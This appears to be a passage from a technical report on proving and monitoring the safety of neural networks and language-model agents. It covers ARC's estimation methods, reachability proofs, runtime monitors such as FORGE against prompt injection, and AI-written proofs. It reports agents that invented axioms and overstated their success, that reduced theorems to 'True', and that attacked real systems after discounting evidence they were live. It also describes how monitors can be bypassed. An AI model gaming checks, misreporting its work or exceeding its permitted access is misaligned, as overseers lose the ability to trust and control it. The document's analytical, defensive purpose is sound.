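The algorithm must be at least as accurate as averaging 1/ε² random runs, and it has about as much time as those runs take. If ε is 0.01, that is 10,000 runs. The algorithm's time and error are averaged over randomly chosen questions because, if there were only one question, the "explanation" could simply contain the answer.

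The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must never assume that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose a network returns 0 or 1 for each of 2ⁿ inputs, and an uninformative explanation suggests an average of zero. If the algorithm checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, it should estimate the average as 100/2ⁿ, whereas sampling would estimate 1. The algorithm's estimate is far too low if the network does always return 1, but ARC expects a short explanation of that fact to exist, and the algorithm could use it. The rule is meant for networks that behave well on every tested input but badly on others, for which sampling gives wrong estimates.

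ARC claims only that its method matches sampling, because some networks contain randomness that has no shorter description. If the average depends on 1,024 effectively random values and there is time to check 512, either method has a squared error of about 1/512. ARC's method could do much better than sampling on networks with more structure, which ARC expects to include trained ones.

Under the principle, a good explanation exists, but an engineer also has to find it. A second version of the conjecture therefore adds an algorithm that tracks the network's training and builds the explanation in time proportional to the training time. If the algorithm took as long as training, it would double the total computation, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

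### Cumulant propagation

ARC's most developed method works through a network layer by layer, as bound propagation does, but it tracks the distribution of the values instead of their limits. For example, if the input x to the toy network max(0, x) + max(0, −x) follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each unit has an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Adding the two averages gives the network's average output, about 0.798, without running the network.

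With more layers, the values no longer follow a normal distribution exactly. After each layer, the method estimates all cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution's shape, up to some order K. First-order cumulants are the averages, second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution. For a layer of 256 units, a full table of third-order cumulants has 16.8 million entries, and one of fourth-order cumulants has 4.3 billion.

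In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) applied this to randomly weighted multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain networks of fully connected layers. For n units per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. They proved that their method takes time proportional to n/ε², a speed-up by a factor of n. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, a small enough ε and polynomial activation functions. Their experiments used ReLU, which is not a polynomial.

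In networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four layers, they were 10 to 100 times as efficient, and in some cases they reached the same error with under a hundredth of the operations. With eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate how often a unit's value exceeds a threshold, with about as many operations as running the network on 5,695 samples. The error stayed below 30% for probabilities of around two in a million, where that many samples would usually include no case above the threshold.

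These figures count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that its programs often take more wall-clock time than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised them for the hardware, which seems fixable. A more basic limitation is that the error guarantee holds only on average over random weights, so it does not cover any particular network. The usual error formula for sampling applies to every network, including one that somebody has tampered with.

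### Depth and training

To improve the method for deeper networks, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran the White-Box Estimation Challenge in 2026, with $150,000 in prizes. Entrants wrote programs to estimate the average output of each unit in a random network's last layer, and the programs could use only a fixed number of operations. The rules allowed sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best methods to avoid it.

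The Phase 1 networks were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling. One of these, described in skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), replaces random inputs with a fixed set of evenly spread ones. It scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling.

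*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), by another entrant, compiles the methods that participants published. According to its first version, third-order cumulant propagation was 46 times as accurate as sampling at four layers but only 1.3 times as accurate at 32. Small errors in the estimated averages pass from layer to layer without shrinking, so they accumulate. Tracking fourth-order cumulants at 32 layers took more than 122 GB of memory. One team found a less demanding way to approximate them and cut the error by 77% compared with the third-order method, but jamesrahenry notes that the error was still about eight times that of the best sampling rule. The final public rescoring removed two leading entries whose accuracy no published method could explain.

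The post *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* gives one entrant's measurements of how width and depth affect the comparison. Each number is the squared error of a sampling-free method divided by that of plain sampling with matched computation, so values below 1 mean the sampling-free method had the lower error.

| Layers | 64 wide | 256 wide | 1,024 wide |
|---|---|---|---|
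| 4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.07 | 0.78 |

At Phase 1's dimensions, this method only matches plain sampling, and the better sampling entries easily beat plain sampling. For Phase 2, which closed on 17 October, the organisers changed the networks to 1,024 units and 16 layers to make cumulant methods more competitive. In the table, the method without sampling has an eightfold advantage at that setting.

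Large language models are also very wide for their depth, so their depth may not rule out the method. Training is the bigger problem. Random weights produce values that are nearly normal, with departures that shrink as the order rises, so the method can ignore high orders. Training can create dependence that appears only at high orders. Suppose three units each output 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the third always equals the product of the other two. Every pair is uncorrelated, so a method that tracks only averages and covariances would miss the dependence. With ten such units, where the first nine are independent and the tenth is their product, the dependence appears only at tenth order.

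No version of the method has a useful guarantee for fully trained networks yet. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees no longer apply once training changes the weights. In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the output weights are trained.

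### Can anyone explain a large network completely?

Proofs in the style of Gross and colleagues need an explanation of nearly everything that affects the output, and recent evidence on whether people can produce one is mixed. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that large networks are much tidier than researchers had thought. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes the work's estimate, from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. Mowshowitz considers this an important result but thinks some of the reaction overstated it.

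Even if the estimate is right, knowing a neuron's main function is not enough for a proof. The proof also needs an inequality that bounds the neuron's output on every input, and a bound on the effect of the remaining 10%. Gross and colleagues understood their one-layer network about as well as anyone has understood a network, but their sub-cubic proof guaranteed only 70% accuracy, compared with the network's actual 99.9%.

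In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how one interpretability team turned to more practical goals and now chooses work that it can test on safety problems in today's models. One team's change of plan is some evidence that experienced researchers expect useful results sooner from other work than from trying to explain a network fully, though it does not show that full explanation is impossible.

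ARC answers that no human needs to understand the explanation, which can be as large and unreadable as the network as long as an algorithm can use it. AI might also do some of the work for compact proofs. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* describes a report that GPT-6 Astra recognised from the weights alone that a small network had been trained to play the video game Pong. According to the article, the networks in the report were thousands of times smaller than Astra, and a comprehensive understanding of the most advanced models is still a long way off. An untrustworthy AI could safely supply ideas for a compact proof, since a wrong explanation cannot make the bound false. ARC's estimates lack this protection, because the algorithm has to use its explanation unchecked. ARC calculates that requiring explanations to be checkable would multiply the allowed running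 time by the number of parameters, which it does not expect to be feasible.

Another objection is that the assumptions behind an estimate, such as independence, can be wrong. One ARC researcher accepts this in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, but replies that whenever such an assumption fails, there is a structural reason that a better explanation could include. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't help an engineer who can't tell that the explanation is incomplete.

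Someone could also hide the structure on purpose. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot feasibly be found by inspecting the finished weights. ARC plans to record the structure while training creates it. For such backdoors, the record would have to include how the trainer drew the initial random weights, because the trainer hides the backdoor there. A buyer who receives only the finished network could not use this approach.

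Nobody has a formula for the prompts that users will type, so the same post proposes learning the input distribution from samples and analysing only the network mechanistically. It argues that training may have optimised the network to look good to its testers, whereas nothing has optimised the world's data to fool them. This argument is less convincing when attackers supply the inputs.

According to the post, ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case in which an explanation of structure corrects an estimate. The author says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

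## Keeping an invariant over many steps

Most of the methods described so far check what a network does in a single pass. But a controller or an agent acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Small risks can therefore add up, and a series of individually harmless actions can end in a violation.

### How small risks add up

Suppose an agent violates its invariant with probability 10⁻⁵ on each action, independently of the others. Over n actions, the probability of at least one violation is

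1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ

If an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of violating an invariant on each action, independently of the others, the chance of at least one violation is about 1% over 1,000 actions, 9.5% over 10,000 and 63% over 100,000. A company that runs a million sessions of 1,000 actions a day would see violations in about 10,000 of them. To keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 per session, the agent's violation rate must be below about 10⁻⁷ per action, and showing that at 95% confidence takes about 30 million actions without a violation. Testing whole sessions takes the same amount of work, since it requires 30,000 sessions of 1,000 actions each.

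Even if violations depend on each other, the chance of at least one in a session cannot exceed the sum of the 1,000 separate probabilities, which is 1%. If violations come in bursts of ten, only one session in a thousand contains any. But the sum has to use the true rate at each point in the session. An early mistake can put the agent in a situation that its testers never tried, where the rate may be far above 10⁻⁵. Tests of whole sessions include some of these situations, which tests of single actions may miss.

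If a proof shows that no action can violate the invariant, the risk of a violation stays at zero however many steps the system takes. But some invariants, such as "the aircraft never collide", concern whole sequences of actions rather than single ones.

### Following every possible state

Reachability analysis begins with the set of all permitted starting states. A program computes a set that contains every state the system could be in after one step, then repeats the calculation from that set. Each calculation combines bounds on the network's output with how the physical system moves until the network acts again. If none of the sets up to some time limit, called the horizon, overlaps the forbidden region, the invariant holds until then.

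The computed sets are usually larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow from step to step. Suppose a controller steers a number x towards zero by adding u = −x/2 at each step. If x starts between −1 and 1, the true range halves every time and is about ±0.001 after ten steps. A program that stores separate ranges for x and u doesn't record that u depends on x. It adds a u between −0.5 and 0.5 to an x between −1 and 1, so its range for x grows to ±1.5 after one step and about ±58 after ten.

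Practical tools keep most of this link by expressing u as a formula in x. But the formula is only approximate for a network with ReLUs, so each step adds error and enlarges the computed set of states. The next step starts from this larger set, where the approximation is usually worse. Splitting the starting set into smaller boxes helps, but the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of state variables.

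ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, tests tools for this problem. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) did on 12 benchmarks. The controllers have at most about a thousand neurons, and most horizons are 1 to 20 seconds. The table gives the time each of three tools took to complete a proof on some of the benchmarks. A "step" is one decision by the network.

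| Benchmark | State variables | Steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | 20 | undecided | 67 s | 825 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | smaller start only |
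| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | undecided | no result | smaller start only |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 500 | smaller start only | undecided | no result |

Nobody solved the last two benchmarks as stated. In the docking problem, the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this non-linear rule. CORA's simulations looked stable, but the set of states it computed "explodes over time". In the pole-on-a-cart problem, the network acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps. CORA proved the property only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves 2.6% of the original starting states.

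Splitting accounts for much of the time in the table. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach did not divide it, and could prove the property only for starting ranges one-hundredth as wide. Training also affected verification time. CORA verified the navigation controller trained on sets of states about 180 times faster than the one trained on single states, although the two have the same architecture.

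Violations were quick to find, as they often are for single networks. JuliaReach showed in two seconds that an aircraft controller violates its specification, by simulating a flight from one corner of the starting set. The competition reused its 2025 benchmarks and hardware, and the set of solved problems hardly changed, although JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

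### Replacing the horizon with one step

A proof that a quadrotor stays safe for five seconds doesn't show that it stays safe after that. An inductive invariant can prove safety for any length of time. It is a set of states that contains every starting state and that the system cannot leave in a single step. If the set also contains no forbidden state, the system is safe for as long as it runs, because it starts inside the set and every step keeps it there. The engineer only has to check one step, but must check it from every state in the set.

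For example, a car is d metres from a wall and driving towards it at v metres per second, where v is a whole number. Each second the car covers v metres, and then the controller changes v by −1, 0 or 1. The car must keep d ≥ 0. That condition alone is not inductive, because a car with d = 3 and v = 10 satisfies it, but a second later d is −7 whatever the controller does.

The engineer therefore needs a smaller set. A car that brakes constantly from speed v covers v + (v − 1) + … + 1 = v(v + 1)/2 metres before it stops, so a natural choice is all states with

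d ≥ v(v + 1)/2

If the controller brakes, the new distance is

d − v ≥ v(v + 1)/2 − v = (v − 1)v/2

which is exactly the braking distance at the new speed, v − 1. A stationary car stays where it is. Braking therefore never takes the car out of the set. If a network drives the car, the verifier must show that whatever the network chooses at any state in the set also leads to a state in the set. A car that starts 60 metres away at 10 metres per second is inside, since its braking distance is 55 metres, and the proof then covers the whole drive.

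If the one-step check fails, the system may still be safe, because the step that leaves the set might start from a state the car can never reach. In that case, the engineer has to look for a better set, which takes insight or computation that reachability analysis doesn't require.

A **barrier certificate** describes the set by a function B that is zero or negative inside it and positive outside. For the car, B = v(v + 1)/2 − d. Few systems have such a simple formula, so researchers often train a second network to compute B. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) points out that a trained B is only an approximation and must be verified too, because the system may be able to leave the set it describes. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) notes that most existing methods rely on solvers that scale poorly to deep networks.

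The verification contest's cersyve benchmark contains certificates of this kind for control tasks with two to six state variables. Its networks have the controller and the dynamics built in. The verifier has to prove two inequalities, one establishing that the set contains no forbidden state and the other that no step leaves it. Ladner and colleagues list 12 problems with an average time limit of about 90 seconds. Each task has a pre-trained certificate and a fine-tuned one. α,β-CROWN found six violations in 2025, so training alone doesn't always produce a valid certificate.

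**Lyapunov certificates.** A Lyapunov function V measures how far the system is from a target state. It is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls with every step. For a number x that halves at each step, V = x² works, because the next value is x²/4. Since V never rises, the states with V below any fixed limit form an inductive invariant. Under mild conditions the system also settles at the target, which a barrier certificate does not guarantee.

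The contest's LSNC-ReLU benchmark concerns a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. The network has only 275 parameters. Each of the 80 problems covers the states where V lies between two limits, and tools get about 27 seconds per problem. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team more than halved the running time on Lyapunov problems in 2025 by discarding parts of a case that the tool had already ruled out.

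These certificates cover unlimited time, but the systems have at most six state variables. The ARCH-COMP tools handled 12 variables, but only for five seconds and from a limited set of starting states. A one-step check has to cover a whole region, which gets much harder as the number of variables grows.

### Checking each action instead

An engineer can leave the network unverified and put a simple program between it and the outside world. For the car, the program calculates the state that the network's proposed action would lead to. It allows the action if that state is in the safe set and brakes otherwise. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains controllers by rewarding good outcomes, call such a program a shield. The proof covers only the shield and the car's motion, so it holds however large the network is and however often it changes.

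The shield still needs the inductive invariant. If it blocked only actions that immediately cause a crash, it would let the car reach 10 metres per second at 3 metres from the wall, where no action can prevent one. An invariant that is smaller than necessary is safe but makes the shield brake too often. The shield also does not make the network a good driver, since even a car that never moves satisfies the invariant.

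A program can check each command or message that a language-model agent proposes against a formal policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called FORGE, whose policies are if-then rules in Datalog, a language for querying databases. One rule blocks any email to an outsider that depends on both untrusted input and secret data. To apply this rule, FORGE records every message, command and result in a graph and links each one to those that may have influenced it. If the agent reads a secret file and later writes a harmless-looking email, the graph connects the two.

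Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on customer service, on a group of agents that query a drug database, and on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which documents contain hidden instructions from an attacker. In the AgentDojo rows, every agent also uses a simple prompt-based defence.

| Test | Measure | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail service | tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
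| Drug database | unauthorised queries in 15 runs | 40 | 0 |
| AgentDojo | successful attacks | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo | tasks completed, no attack | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| AgentDojo | average time per run | 5.9 s | 7.7 s |

With 32 agents running at once, the check itself took a median of 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agent's side. Blocked agents often try again, and these extra model calls account for part of the added running time. In customer service, the average time rose by about 5% for airline tasks and not at all for retail. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that five of six enforcement systems had no reported overhead figures, so it is hard to know how typical these results are.

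FORGE blocked at least one action in 33 of the 150 combinations of airline task and model, and in 72 of the 342 for retail. In these combinations, the average success rate was 31 percentage points higher with FORGE for airline tasks and 8 points higher for retail. Blocking an action can help the agent succeed because the agent receives the reason for the block and can correct itself, whereas a wrong cancellation may be impossible to undo. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a similar gain from blocking actions that would silently corrupt the data a task depends on.

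On AgentDojo, the same kind of protection reduced the number of completed tasks by about a quarter. A stricter policy, which blocks most consequential actions once the agent has read anything untrusted, reduced successful attacks to 0.6% but completed only 33% of the ordinary tasks. FORGE treats each message as possibly dependent on everything in the model's history, so one untrusted document marks every later message in that history as possibly influenced by it. A cautious rule therefore has to block more as the session gets longer, much as the sets in reachability analysis grow with each step.

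*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports that, in simulated military and civil tasks, its checks took microseconds per event, stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate action. The checks combined three kinds of rule, and using only one or two let a substantial share of the attacks through. The checks might block some legitimate actions in less tightly regulated work.

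### What a per-action check guarantees

If FORGE's policy forbids an action, the action does not happen, however the model behaves. Palumbo and colleagues state three conditions for this: every relevant action must pass through the monitor, the recorded facts must be correct, and the policy must match what the user wants. If a language model translates the policy from English, no formal guarantee covers the translation, and the specification problems described earlier also apply.

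Some actions can bypass the monitor. FORGE does not cover a program that opens its own network connection outside the instrumented libraries. In most of the attacks still counted as successful on AgentDojo, the agent attempted a forbidden action but FORGE blocked it. The rest, about 0.2% of attacked runs, succeeded through the agent's final reply to the user, which that set-up did not check. A monitor on file commands would also have missed the PocketOS deletion.

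*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that the value of runtime monitoring depends as much on what the agent's log records as on what the rule language can express. For example, a monitor that recorded only folder names could not have caught the deletions through Windows junctions.

A policy can also permit every action in a sequence that ends badly. *Tether* (2026) deals with this by applying induction to the policy. The user describes a bad state, and a language model tries to write a proof that no sequence of permitted actions, however long, can reach it. The proof assistant Lean then checks the proof mechanically. This is feasible because the policy, unlike the agent it restrains, is a short program with an exact definition.

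If the check is a fallible judge instead of an exact rule, the risk again grows with the number of actions. A judge that misses 1% of violations lowers a violation rate of 10⁻⁵ per action to 10⁻⁷, and the risk over 1,000 actions from 1% to 0.01%. But any kind of violation that the judge never recognises still accumulates at its original rate.

### Answers that come with a proof

For some questions, the model can supply the evidence itself. Suppose it answers that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. To prove this, it can add the equation

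21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071

A small program checks the equation and confirms that 21 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 462 and 1,071 must divide the right-hand side, so it cannot be larger than 21. The check takes only a few multiplications and divisions, and it doesn't depend on the model's reliability or on how the model found the answer.

Amit and colleagues train Self-Proving Models, which try to prove to a verifier that their answers are correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that the verifier is fixed and hand-written, and questions the model about each answer when the model gives it. With a sound verifier, no model can get a wrong answer accepted, except with a small probability if the verifier chooses its questions at random. This holds on every input, including ones an attacker picks. The model's success rate at producing acceptable proofs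 is an average over some distribution of questions, and ordinary testing can measure it. When the model fails to produce an acceptable proof, the user gets no verified answer.

The method works only for questions where a program can check a proof with little computation, which excludes questions such as whether a user meant to permit a deletion. If a person does the checking, the guarantee weakens, because the theory assumes the verifier carries out each check correctly.

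### Every guarantee depends on a model of the environment

The proof about the car assumes that braking lowers the speed by 1 metre per second each second. It is correct under that assumption, but it doesn't cover an icy road where braking is only half as strong. On that road, a car that starts braking 55 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second, on the edge of the safe set, hits the wall in the seventh second at 7 metres per second.

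In two ARCH-COMP benchmarks, the result depends on such an assumption. In one, nine small networks advise a pilot how to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot chooses an acceleration from a permitted range. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved safety assuming the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but both found a violation assuming the pilot chooses the one that brings the aircraft closest together. In the other benchmark, a network balances a pendulum. Three tools proved that it meets its specification if it updates its command every 0.05 seconds, but immrax, which models the network as reacting continuously, found that it fails.

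The Lyapunov benchmark has this problem in a less visible form. It models the quadrotor with a small network trained to imitate the aircraft's motion, so a proof covers the real aircraft only as far as the network is accurate. Engineers can allow for bounded errors by proving the step for every motion within some margin of the model, but then they have to justify the margin.

For language-model agents, the environment includes everything their commands can reach. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A monitor that allowed attacks on the assumption that every target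 was simulated would have approved these attacks.

Engineers can check some assumptions while the system runs. A shield can compare the car's measured speed with the predicted one and keep a larger distance when the brakes are weak. A test environment can attempt to connect to an outside server before each session and block the session if the connection succeeds. Such checks are easy to run, but they detect only the mismatches someone thought to look for, and sometimes too late to keep the system safe, as when a shield first detects ice with the car already at the edge of the safe set.

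## What proof assistants add, and what a proof costs to write

A network verifier checks only whether a given network can produce a forbidden output. The claim that a shielded car never hits the wall, however long it drives and whichever network controls it, has a different form. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, can handle claims of almost any form. A person or an AI system writes the proof, and the program checks it.

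### Definitions, theorem, proof and kernel

The toy network that computes the absolute value of x is small enough to write out in Lean in full, with the claim that its output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1:

```
def f (x : ℚ) : ℚ := max 0 x + max 0 (-x)

theorem f_le_one (x : ℚ) (lo : -1 ≤ x) (hi : x ≤ 1) : f x ≤ 1 := by
  unfold f
  rw [max_def, max_def]
  split_ifs <;> linarith
```

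The first line defines the network as a function on fractions (ℚ), with its weights as constants. The next line states the theorem that f(x) is at most 1 for every x that satisfies the two conditions. Everything after "by" is the proof. It replaces each max with an if-else, splits the problem into the four combinations of cases, and calls linarith, a procedure that proves linear inequalities by adding up the known ones.

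Commands like linarith are tactics, programs that search for a proof and write it out in elementary logical steps. The kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, then checks every step. If a tactic produces a faulty step, the kernel rejects it, so nobody has to trust the tactics or whoever chose them. (Bugs in the kernel itself are a matter for the next section.)

The kernel cannot check whether the definitions and the theorem are the ones the user needs. If the author typed a minus sign instead of the plus sign in the first line, f would be the other toy network, which outputs x unchanged. The kernel would still accept the same proof, and the theorem would be correct, but it would be about a network the author didn't mean to verify.

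Finding a proof can take years, but checking one means following steps already written down. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 17 million lines of Lean that Alpöge had produced with the AI model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the non-profit that develops Lean reported the next day that it had run the checker and had "full confidence" in the result.

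### What proofs cost when people wrote them

The best-known figures for the effort of a proof come from seL4, a microkernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, counts 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code in the kernel. The proof covers 7,500 lines of the C and takes 200,000 lines of Isabelle, about 27 for every line verified. Design, documentation, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years.

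In 2009 slides, NICTA, the Australian institute where the group then worked, attributed 12 of those person-years to proving the kernel and 10 to general tools and libraries, and estimated that a second such proof would take 6 person-years (NICTA, 2009). Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the kernel proof took twenty years, which confuses person-years with calendar time. A team of ten does 20 person-years of work in two years.

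The total cost of seL4 was less than $400 per line of code, excluding the one-off tools, according to the blog post *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016). A similar microkernel without a proof had cost a third to a half as much. NICTA's slides list 16 bugs found by testing and 460 found during verification. Of those 460, 160 were in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification, which was supposed to define correct behaviour.

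CompCert, the other standard example, is a compiler that translates C programs into assembly code. Its main theorem is that if compilation succeeds and the C program has no undefined behaviour, anything the assembly program observably does is something the C program could have done. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first verified version consisted of 42,000 lines of Rocq and took about three person-years of work over five years.

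CompCert's developers saved work by not proving the register allocator correct, which would have been difficult. The allocator decides which values the processor keeps in its fastest storage. They instead proved the correctness of a second program that checks the allocator's result on every compilation, so the allocator itself can be any program. The same approach is useful for learned systems.

### AlphaProof Code

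In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that AI agents had proved security properties of the code that encrypts Signal messages. The work took four weeks and used a new system called AlphaProof Code. The proofs are about the compiled Arm code of libsignal, the library inside the Signal app. Proving properties of compiled code takes more work than proving them of source code, but a compiler bug cannot invalidate the result.

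According to Tom's Hardware, agents first wrote Lean definitions of the processor's instructions, its memory and the way Linux runs a program. They then specified Signal's cryptography, with about 1.2 million lines of Lean for reasoning about the protocol. Another 5.3 million lines connected the individual instructions in the compiled file to the earlier definitions.

People worked mostly on the specifications. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), researchers worked with AI models to translate Signal's security goals into formal statements, and experts reviewed each one. Agents later audited the finished work and flagged 1% of the codebase for human review. If that means 1% of the Lean, it still left people about 65,000 lines to read.

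The team also put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This tested the specification as well as the agents, because a specification that any program could satisfy would have allowed both bugs.

Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the 6.5 million lines depend on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that readers have to trust. The proof treats the low-level cryptographic components as assumptions and does not cover the rest of the app. Google declined to disclose the cost, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026). The team also built on earlier proofs about smaller parts of the code. The four-week duration is a poor guide to cost, because nobody outside Google knows how many agents were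 running.

### The proof for under $500

Inc. Russia reported a much lower figure, saying that an AI tool had verified Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500, a job that had previously taken three people five months. The original work, *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* by Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), concerns something smaller, the elliptic-curve arithmetic library curve25519-dalek, which Signal uses.

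The run took 11.4 hours at a recorded cost of $466.99. Before it started, people had supplied the formal contract for each public function, a library of trusted definitions and arithmetic facts, and the order in which to tackle the modules. The agent wrote all the intermediate statements and proofs. Sun and colleagues say that the five months and the 11.4 hours are not directly comparable, since the first is calendar time and the second leaves out all this preparation. Their checker, Verus, relies on an automatic solver instead of a small kernel, so a user has to trust more code.

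An earlier version of Sun and colleagues' system shows why an agent's own report of success is unreliable. The agent reported that it had proved 97.1% of the library, but an audit found 11 proofs that rested on axioms it had invented against its instructions. One of these axioms in effect stated that any string of bytes is the correct encoding of any point on the curve. Five other proofs had broken neighbouring modules. Sun and colleagues replaced the instructions with automatic checks that reject new axioms and altered specifications. The model had been capable of the work, since it proved corrected versions of all 11 statements in a fresh session for $45.

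### Where the money goes now

Microsoft's cryptographic library, SymCrypt, gives a better idea of steady production. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) reports 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust, about 14 to 1. Early in the project, one component of one algorithm took the team about six months. An agent now specifies, programs and verifies another whole algorithm in about a week, and people then review the result for a few days. Better tools account for some of the improvement, but the paper does not estimate how much.

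| Project | What the proof covers | Lines of proof | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 7,500 lines of C | 200,000 | 25 person-years, including design and new tools |
| CompCert, first version | a C compiler | 42,000, including the compiler | about 3 person-years |
| SymCrypt (2026) | 16,700 lines of Rust | 237,000 | about a week per added algorithm, plus review |
| CompCert4Lean (2026) | CompCert, moved from Rocq to Lean | 392,000, including the compiler | one expert for six weeks, 83.5 billion tokens |
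| curve25519-dalek (2026) | a Rust library | not stated | $467, after people wrote the contracts |
| Signal (2026) | compiled libsignal | 6.5 million | four weeks, cost undisclosed |

When Wang and colleagues used agents to move CompCert to Lean, reviewing and repairing the translated definitions and theorem statements took 59% of the agents' tokens, while the main stage of proof writing took 27%. Some of this work was needed, since the first review found that agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to "True", which Lean accepts because it is a valid theorem with a trivial proof. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages to the agents gave technical direction, though the agents had the original definitions and proofs to work from.

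Small proofs now cost very little. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), agents proved every theorem in VeriContest, a benchmark for program verification. The median proof took three minutes, and each cost about a dollar. The paper does not settle whether proofs would cost as little for customers' code, where somebody has to write the specifications from scratch.

The budget must also cover failed searches. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* gives a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem for an earlier DeepMind system, which solved nine of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted. When an agent stops without a proof, the engineer doesn't know whether the theorem is false or just hard to prove, whereas a network verifier that runs to completion returns either a proof or a counterexample.

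### What can be proved about a learned system

The easiest theorems to prove are about the software around the network. For the shielded car, with d as its distance from the wall, an engineer can state the guarantee like this:

for every function π from states to proposed actions, and every whole number n, a shielded car that starts in the safe set has d ≥ 0 after n steps

The proof is by induction on n and uses only the braking formula. It treats the network as an unknown function π, so it doesn't depend on the network's weights.

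*PerMIT* (2026) applies this idea to language-model agents with a lasting memory, where an attacker might plant text for the agent to read later. Its Lean theorems hold for arbitrary agent strategies. One proves that two runs under independently chosen attacks produce the same operations, replies and protected data if the transcript meets stated conditions. Writing the theorems in Lean also exposed mistakes in the specification. The machine-checked part covers only a single user, and it does not establish whether the agent behaves well without an attacker.

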